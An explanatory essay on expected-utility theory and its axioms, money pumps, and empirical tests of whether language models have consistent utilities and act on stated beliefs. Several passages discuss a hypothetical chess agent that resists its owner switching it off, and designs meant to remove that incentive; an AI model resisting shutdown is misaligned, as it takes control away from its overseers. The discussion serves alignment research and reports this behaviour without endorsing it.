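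For the cautious agent, the value of a gamble also depends on which other gambles it evaluates at the same time. The agent would sell one even chance of 0 or 10 for a certain 3. But the total from 100 independent gambles like this will almost certainly be close to 500, and if the agent evaluates them as a single gamble, their risk-weighted value is about 472, or 4.7 each. It should therefore refuse 300 for the set, although it would accept 3 for any one gamble in isolation. The designer of such an agent has to decide which choices it should evaluate together. If total utility is the sum of the separate results, an expected-utility maximiser values each gamble at 5 either way.

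### Regret and the description of outcomes

Defenders of the axioms can also accept Allais's choices and deny that they break independence. Someone who wins nothing with gamble B has turned down a certain million, which most people would bitterly regret, whereas someone who wins nothing with D has only had bad luck. If these are two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears, because U(0) no longer has to have the same value in both inequalities.

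The agent prefers A to B only if the regret is strong enough. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2, "nothing, after turning down a million" must have a utility below −9. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a utility below −1 is enough.

John Broome's example of Maurice, which Buchak discusses, shows why outcomes sometimes need such detail. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences seem circular, like the traveller's. Yet staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes, his preferences aren't circular.

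As with Broome's reply about the coin toss for medicine, the danger is that finer descriptions can make any choices fit the axioms. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. This looks like a money pump, but perhaps the agent values a banana at the first moment more than an apple then, and an apple at the third moment more than a carrot then.

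Completeness also requires Maurice to rank "home instead of Rome" against "home instead of the mountains", though nobody can offer him that choice. If a theorist can fill in such preferences however she likes, she can make any behaviour look consistent.

Broome's limit on such distinctions depends on which preferences are rational. James Dreier instead distinguishes two outcomes if the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit does so if they differ in a property the agent wants or wants to avoid. Applying Dreier's or Pettit's limit requires knowledge of the agent's mind.

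The designer of an artificial agent with an explicit utility function can see from the function which differences between histories matter. If the function gives the same score to winning nothing with or without regret, regret cannot excuse a choice that breaks the rule. A designer who wants the agent to take its owner's regret into account can include that regret in the histories the function scores.

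### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

Savage changed his choice after studying the table. If most people would do the same, the choices people make in Allais's problem are weaker evidence against the axioms, because those people would take them back. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

The participants first saw six axioms, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each axiom, they decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier experimenters had used to produce violations. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing. Any of these decisions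 could determine their payment.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom, to check that they were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. On average, participants selected the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. But those who had selected an axiom were no less likely to violate it than those who had not.

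| Rule that the choices violated | Number of violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as choices that participants themselves considered mistakes. They suspect that many conflicts went unresolved because participants were tired. In a version where rejecting an axiom cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

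The results for independence are much weaker than the total suggests. In an online study of 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent too. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people adjusted their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and for the requirement that someone who picks a lottery out of three should still pick it when only one of the others is available. They repeated the experiment on this requirement with 451 new participants and confirmed the original pattern, though the effects were smaller.

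They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out. Alternatively, people may understand independence and reject it. Bayle and colleagues cite recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to give people a better chance to reject the axioms. They left out the absurd opposites, which might have made the axioms look good by comparison. They let participants reconsider all their choices, whether or not they had endorsed the axiom. One group also saw the lotteries in a table that made it easy to notice possible regrets.

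One of their problems has these prizes:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. On the probabilities alone, the first is better. Yet someone who picks it may win nothing and learn that she would have won €30 with the second. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3 instead, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second lottery.

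Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the participant kept it and did not endorse the axiom in the end. Among the violations they could classify clearly, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Of the participants they could classify, almost half of the total, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one. The study tested a close relative of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, though not the axiom itself. Under this condition, changing a prize shared by two lotteries must not change which lottery is preferred, and Allais's choices violate it.

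The experiments support transitivity better than independence. They also show that the proportion of "mistakes" depends on how the experimenter presents the axioms. Even if everyone accepted the axioms, that would not prove that a rational agent must obey them, but defenders can no longer assume that people who understand independence will accept it.

### Options that an agent does not rank

An agent that violates completeness has no preference between some options and is not indifferent between them either. Suppose a rescue robot can carry either a painting or a manuscript out of a burning museum, and its goals don't settle which matters more. If it were indifferent, adding £10 to the painting would make it prefer the painting. If it still prefers neither, it has a gap in its preferences.

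A gap in the robot's preferences can lead to a loss. The robot starts with the painting and £10 and exchanges them for the manuscript, which it does not consider worse. It then exchanges the manuscript for the painting alone, which it also does not consider worse, and so loses £10. But nothing forced it to make these exchanges, whereas the traveller preferred each new city to the last.

Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the robot can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the painting with £10, it will not accept the painting alone. Sami Petersen proposed a more general rule in the same year and proved that an agent following it avoids plans worse than others it could have chosen at the start. Both rules let an agent avoid sure losses without ranking every pair of options.

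Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the same principle that Hammond needed for independence, that what an agent may rationally choose now should depend only on the options still ahead of it. Thornley's policy violates this principle, because a robot that had started with the manuscript could exchange it for the painting, while one that had given up the painting and £10 could not. Someone who lets McClennen's agent keep to its plan has no obvious reason to object to a robot whose choices depend on what it has turned down.

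In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee, each of whose members can veto any change, and argued that the members would benefit from making a deal. Suppose one member cares only about paintings and the other only about manuscripts. The agent will soon be offered either three paintings for a manuscript or three manuscripts for a painting, with equal probability. If the members wait, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree in advance to accept either, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 of the objects it cares about. The deal commits the agent to exchanging paintings for manuscripts at certain rates, so it starts to behave as if it ranked them. On this argument, the agent has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences that it expects to matter, but not every gap.

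Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to predict behaviour. He uses "preference" to mean what an agent would choose if given the choice. Thornley asks whether an advanced system will actually decide by maximising expected utility, and a system might behave predictably without ranking everything.

Thornley has since proposed deliberately designing agents with gaps in their preferences. The chess agent resisted its owner because it preferred a history with 1,000 more wins to a history with three. Thornley's proposed agent has preferences between histories in which its owner switches it off at the same time, but none between histories in which she switches it off at different times. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay the switch-off. If rationality required complete preferences, an agent that became more rational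 might lose this safeguard.

### Risks that no prize can justify

Bales reports that continuity is the only one of the four axioms for which nobody has found a money pump. An agent violates continuity if it would like to gain £100 but refuses to accept any risk of a death to get it, however small. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of a death, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may be extravagant, but they are not a certain loss, because each reduces a risk the agent cares about.

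Without continuity, one number is not enough to represent the agent's preferences. Representing them may take two, such as expected deaths and expected money, with money used only to break ties in expected deaths. Almost every action slightly changes the risk of a death, so exact ties are rare, and a designer who gives avoiding deaths absolute priority should expect it to control nearly all of the agent's decisions.

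Bales thinks it reasonable to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, but not to treat it as proved by the threat of exploitation. Unbounded utilities cause separate problems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms avoid these if the agent considers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

### Would advanced AI systems come to follow the rule?

Bales accepts that the threat of losses puts some pressure on AI systems to become consistent, but he doubts that this pressure is strong enough to make them the expected-utility maximisers that Omohundro predicts.

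He points out that successful organisations tolerate exploitable preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, even though each member's may be consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, so the losses are probably small or the benefits of voting outweigh them.

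An agent loses money to a money pump only if it encounters the right sequence of offers. Someone who wants to exploit the agent this way must know its preferences and have the goods to trade. Such a person could also lie to the agent, threaten it or take advantage of knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect the agent against any of these.

Meeting the axioms also has drawbacks. Developers could instead use the effort to make the system better at reasoning about finance, for example. Exact consistency over a detailed model of the world may require more computation than any machine can do. A system with circular preferences might even have a reason not to give its successor consistent ones. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will use resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

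Greater intelligence may not bring an agent closer to satisfying the axioms. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people do. One explanation is that people notice more differences between options, so their preferences can conflict in more ways.

Bales therefore expects that the pressure will bring advanced systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations they meet often and where somebody might actually exploit them. Omohundro could reply that a system capable of rewriting itself would find consistency much easier to achieve than a company board does. Bales's argument doesn't rule this out, but the reply needs an estimate of how hard consistency would be for such a system, which money pumps alone can't provide.

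Even if a system came to satisfy the axioms, we could not predict its behaviour from that alone. Bales argues that a useful prediction also requires some knowledge of the system's utility function, which we might get by studying current training methods. The chess agents all maximised expected utility, but whether they resisted being switched off depended on what their utility functions scored.

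## Checking whether an agent maximises expected utility

An engineer with access to an agent's design can look for a utility function, a set of probabilities and a step that combines them, and so can establish that the agent follows the expected-utility rule. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can at best establish that some expected-utility maximiser would have made the same choices, which means very little without further conditions.

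### Inspecting the design

The robot that looks for pets is easy to check because its table lists utilities and probabilities, and its program multiplies and adds them. The engineer should also change a number and see whether the robot responds as the formula predicts. If she raises the utility of a spider from −10 to −6, the robot should still take action 2. If she raises it to −5, the robot should switch to action 1. If the robot takes action 2 in both cases, something other than the table is determining its decisions.

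The second step matters because a design can contain parts that don't affect the agent's behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) imagines a system whose internal predictions of the future are very accurate but have no effect on what it does.

A neural network has no labelled table of utilities, but researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first inferred utilities from the choices of language models, then trained probes to predict those utilities. The probes worked better on larger models. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices change, as with the spider.

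### A utility function for every policy

Suppose the observer knows everything an agent would do but nothing about its design. Take any policy that specifies one action after each interaction history. A complete history is *compatible* with the policy if every action in it is the one the policy specifies at that point. Let U(*h*) be 1 if *h* is compatible and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy produces only compatible histories, whatever its surroundings do. Its expected utility is therefore

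EU(policy) = Σₕ P(h | policy) × U(h) = Σₕ P(h | policy) × 1 = 1

No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have a higher expected utility. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, and the proof works for any probabilities the observer cares to assign. (If the policy sometimes picks actions at random, the observer can count every action it might pick as compatible. It still scores 1, though other policies may tie with it.)

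The proof applies to a thermostat, and to Shah's examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A. The traveller who paid to go round in a circle also counts as maximising expected utility, with a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which he goes round and 0 to the rest.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because its axioms are about preferences between all lotteries, including many that the agent will never face. Someone who knew all those preferences might find that they break an axiom. But Shah argues that an observer of behaviour sees only which history the agent brought about when others were available, and can always rank that history first.

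### What Shah and Ngo concluded

Shah concluded that nobody can infer that a system has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent and looks consistent. The argument that machines will resist being switched off, for example, is about systems that pursue goals, and the twitching robot maximises a utility function without pursuing any. He also questioned the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That error could lead to a stubbed toe, but not to a disaster.

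He agreed that no one would build the twitching robot, but this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the theorems. He also expected an agent with an explicit utility function to usually pursue goals, since a function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the observer could avoid the problem by assigning utilities to states of the world at single moments. His *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers a traveller much like Omohundro's, who pays for three trips and ends up where he began. If each city has a fixed utility and he could have stayed put, his choices are inconsistent.

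Ngo found two problems with scoring states. First, it rules out ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single state contains enough information to determine whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or false. Second, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because he comes back older and with memories of the trip. An observer who treats this as a new state can again explain every choice as maximising utility.

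People usually ignore such differences, but the axioms do not require an agent to do so. Ngo therefore preferred to predict behaviour using a looser notion of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement, rather than formal consistency. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that consistency is compatible with any behaviour. But a companion piece by Katja Grace, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that inconsistency still creates pressure for change. When an agent loses by its own standards, it and its makers have a reason to reform its preferences, and consistent competitors may do better. This pressure applies to a traveller who would rather have kept his money, but not to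 the twitching robot, which has no preferences for its choices to frustrate. AI Impacts also allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

### Which utility functions to allow

The proof relies on the observer's freedom to choose any utility function. Bales suggests simplicity as one limit on this choice, since successful agents may tend to have simple utility functions, or at least ones they can compute in a reasonable time.

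Requiring the utility function to be simple excludes many of the functions in the proof. Suppose an agent with two actions and two possible observations acts for ten steps, and a coin toss decided each entry in its policy. The policy has 1,023 entries, one for each sequence of observations the agent might receive before acting. A utility function that rewards exactly this policy will usually take about as many bits to write down as the policy has entries, so an observer who attributes it to the agent hasn't explained the agent's behaviour.

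But the twitching robot still passes, because "1 if it twitches at every step" is a very short description of a utility function. To exclude the robot, the observer can require utility to depend on something other than the agent's own actions. She might check whether the twitching reliably causes any particular result in the room.

An observer checking whether an agent maximises expected utility also has to limit which probabilities she can attribute to it. Suppose she insists that a chess player's utility is the number of games it wins, and the player resigns on the first move of every game. The player still maximises expected utility if it is certain that resigning wins. Bales suggests that an advanced system's probabilities might roughly follow the evidence, which would rule out such a belief.

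### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used the restriction to outside results to define a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is right to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The observer's hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The calculation has three steps:

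1. For each level of success a mouse could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here this means moving towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
2. Find the level that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives both directions a probability of one half.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The even prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese reaches the maximum of 0.69.

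The same definition gives scores for other mice. In the last column, the utility function can be any function of what the mouse saw and which way it moved.

| Behaviour | Score for cheese | Score if its own moves count |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
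| A coin toss every time | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is a version of the twitching robot. If utility can depend on the mouse's own moves, some utility function fits its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score if the class of utility functions is rich enough. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

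A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. Doubling the utilities changes none of the scores. An agent scores 0 for any result that it cannot affect.

In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging the target area. The agent still behaved optimally, but the score for that goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. When they used the method to search for the utility function, the score stayed high. The search found a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, which fitted the agent's route better.

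The observer has to guess what the agent might be aiming at. If the mouse is looking for water and she measures only cheese, it may look aimless. She also needs access to the environment to try out other policies. In large environments, the calculation may be impractical.

### Belief or desire?

Even if an observer is sure that an agent maximises expected utility, its choices may not reveal which part of its motive is belief and which is desire. Suppose an agent decides whether to take a cover on a delivery. If its utility for a result can depend on the weather, two quite different agents behave identically:

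| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Utility in rain, with and without the cover | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 |
| Utility in dry weather, with and without the cover | 6 and 10 | 6 and 10 |
| Expected utility of taking the cover | 7 | 9.33 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 6 | 8 |

The second agent assigns twice as much utility as the first to each outcome in the rain, but puts the odds of rain at 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 1. Both of its expected utilities are 4/3 times the first agent's, so it ranks the actions the same way. The two agents would agree on the ranking of any set of actions that do not affect the weather. More generally, if the observer multiplies the utilities in each state *s* by a positive number k(s), divides the probability of that state by k(s), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, every expected utility is multiplied by the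 same factor.

Watching an agent learn does not help to tell the two apart. If both agents hear a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather, Bayes' rule multiplies each one's odds on rain by 3. The second agent's odds are still half the first's, and the two still agree about every choice.

Insurance raises the same problem. A householder who buys expensive flood cover may overestimate the chance of a flood, or may reasonably think that money will be worth more to her if her house floods. An observer can assume, as Savage's theorem does, that a prize is worth the same in every state, but the agent's choices cannot confirm this. An observer who does not assume it needs other evidence, such as the agent's design or the probabilities it states.

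### Four practical tests

A tester can still learn a lot by deciding in advance which differences between options count. If she treats tea now and tea in five minutes as the same option, a cycle of choices counts as a failure to maximise expected utility.

| Test | What the tester does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | She offers every pair from a set of options | The agent picks tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea |
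| Changed odds | She varies the chance of the better prize | The agent accepts a gamble at a 0.6 chance of winning and refuses it at 0.8 |
| Rewording | She describes the same options differently or swaps their order | The agent accepts a treatment that 90 per cent survive and refuses one that kills 10 per cent |
| Stated probabilities | She asks for a probability, then separately offers a choice that depends on it | The agent signs a contract when it gives itself a 0.4 chance of success and declines the same terms at 0.9 |

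The tests are stronger together, because an observer can fit a utility function to some choices and use it to predict others. The patient with back pain was indifferent at a 0.7 chance of a cure, which fixed the only free number on his utility scale. If he maximises expected utility, he should refuse every such treatment with a lower chance, accept every one with a higher chance, and rank any mixture of the three results by its expected utility. The utility function in the proof fits everything he has done but doesn't predict his future choices.

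In the rewording test, the tester has to be sure that the two versions of a decision are equivalent. Yamin and colleagues built all their versions of a decision from one threshold in their training experiment on six small language models. With a threshold of 0.2, an insurance policy costs 100 and pays out 500, and a bet risks 100 to gain 400. An agent that maximises expected money should buy the policy or take the bet if the event's probability is above 0.2. But an agent with 1,000 units and logarithmic utility would insure against a loss of 500 at probabilities above about 0.15, and take the bet only above about 0.24. At a probability of 0.2, it would buy the insurance and refuse the bet, and a tester who ignored risk aversion would wrongly count this as a failure to maximise expected utility.

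Most real agents also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the tester needs a model of the randomness. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) uses a broad class of "near-rational" agents that maximise expected utility minus a penalty on their choice probabilities. Ortega's agent, which is penalised for departing from its default behaviour, belongs to this class.

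### How consistent are people?

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, tested 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance of being the one that did. The price of a point in each account changed between decisions.

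The researchers scored consistency with an index from 0 to 1, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a participant has a budget of 100. In one decision, a point in the first account costs 1 and a point in the second costs 2, and she buys 20 and 40. In another, the prices are swapped and she buys 40 and 20. Each time, she could have bought the other combination for 80, so her choices contradict each other in the same way as in the experiments on giving. The contradiction disappears if the researchers count an alternative as available only when it costs less than 80 per cent of the budget, so her index is 0.8. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

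The average score on the consistency index was about 0.88. Younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent, and men were more consistent than women. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after the researchers controlled for income, education and family structure. More consistent people may be wealthier because they make better financial decisions, but the experiment did not assign anyone to be more consistent, so it cannot establish the cause.

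A participant can get a perfect score for consistency without maximising expected utility. If she puts everything in the first account every time, she never contradicts herself, but when that account is the more expensive one, she chooses an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. This would maximise her expected utility only if points were worth much more to her when the first account pays. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that counted such choices as errors. The experiments on giving involved no risk, so they could not include this check.

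### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, with only A or B allowed as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability.

They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and chose the numbers that best fitted

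P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and the square root is 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This formula leaves far less freedom to fit the choices than the proof does, because it has only about 1,000 adjustable numbers for 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the fit on choices they had not used to estimate those numbers.

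The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model settled each pair by a coin toss. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

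The small number of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems. Shah's example of an agent that chooses by first letter would have no cycles, yet nobody would say that it values things beginning with A. The lottery result is better evidence, because a consistent ranking of outcomes does not guarantee it. However, the fitted scale is based on how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is based on choices between gambles. The two scales could differ even in a perfect maximiser, so a gap between them would not prove that a model breaks the rule. A shrinking gap is a surprising regularity that the theory does not require.

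A model that is forced to answer must pick one of two outcomes even if it has no preference between them or cannot compare them. If it always answers A, whichever outcome is listed first, the combined figure is 50 per cent, the same as for an indifferent model. Averaging over the order therefore hides a failure of the rewording test. On the open questions, up to 40 per cent of answers, even in the largest models, were not the ones that the fitted utilities ranked first.

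In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although they say the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They estimated this exchange rate by fitting the utility of *N* lives in each country as *a* × ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, a tenfold rate corresponds to a gap of 2.3 × *a* between the values of *b*. An error of 0.7 × *a* in that gap would change the rate to five or twenty, so the direction of the preference is more certain than its size. Because the model may deny the preference, it is also unclear whether the inferred preference or the model's direct answer would guide it in a real decision.

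GPT-4o also discounted delayed money hyperbolically, a pattern that can lead an agent to abandon its plans. The experiment offered only choices between money now and money later, so it did not test whether GPT-4o would abandon a plan.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* asks language models for the probability that a patient has an illness and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Yamin and colleagues then apply two tests that assume nothing about the model's utility function except that it depends only on the action and the illness.

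The first test is whether the decision helps to predict the illness once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and treats 40 of them. If 18 of the treated patients turn out to be ill, but only 12 of the other 60, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. The second test is whether the model becomes more likely to treat as its stated probability rises. Both tests are needed, because a model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass the first. Across four medical settings, the stated probabilities imperfectly summarised what the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

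The restriction on utility deals with a version of the problem of separating belief from desire. A model might recommend tests for patients with swollen ankles because it assigns them a higher probability of illness, or because its utility function gives extra weight to testing them. Yamin and colleagues point out that no observation can distinguish these two explanations, and they choose to attribute the difference in recommendations to belief.

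*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) uses contracts that pay if the model succeeds at a task. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. For each level of wealth, the researchers look for a threshold that separates the chances it accepts from those it declines, and then work out a utility function for profit. A model is cautious if it accepts only when its stated chance is above 0.7, even though it would break even at 0.5. If no threshold fits a model's choices, they are inconsistent.

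A model can also pass a test at one set of stakes and fail it at another. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *c*, and saying nothing earns 0. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 0.5 when *c* is 1 and 0.9 when *c* is 9. A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer when *c* is 1 but say nothing when *c* is 9, because answering would then be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that the models it tested could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe.

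*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the beliefs that five models stated with the beliefs implied by their choices of experiment. The correlation was 0.76 over more than 13,000 reasoning traces. In 35 per cent of the batches of experiments, the models did not select any option to which they had given the highest belief. This need not be a failure, because an agent may test a less promising candidate if it would learn more from the result, just as the agent at the two doors gave up some utility to get a signal before opening either.

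The most favourable results come from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested models including Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 separate outputs, some probabilities and some decisions. An expected-utility maximiser would treat many of the decisions as equivalent. For example, an instruction to act above a probability of one third is equivalent to an instruction to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

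They then tried to explain all 16 outputs for a case with a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the outputs correctly predicted the order of the others about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A model can rank cases correctly and still make the wrong decisions. If it is told to test patients whose risk is above one third, it might test only those above 0.6. It would rank every patient consistently but miss many who should have had the test. Smolin and Wilder found that some of the less capable models made decisions that reflected a shared belief but used the wrong threshold. Such a model has something like a belief, but it is not maximising the utility function in its instructions. The results varied so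 much with capability that they have to be measured again for each new model.

Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason about a case for a while, then continued from that point several times and compared the beliefs in the separate continuations. The beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. This complicates every experiment in which a model gives a probability in one conversation and makes a decision in another. If the two disagree, the model may have failed to act on its belief, or it may have reasoned to a different belief the second time.
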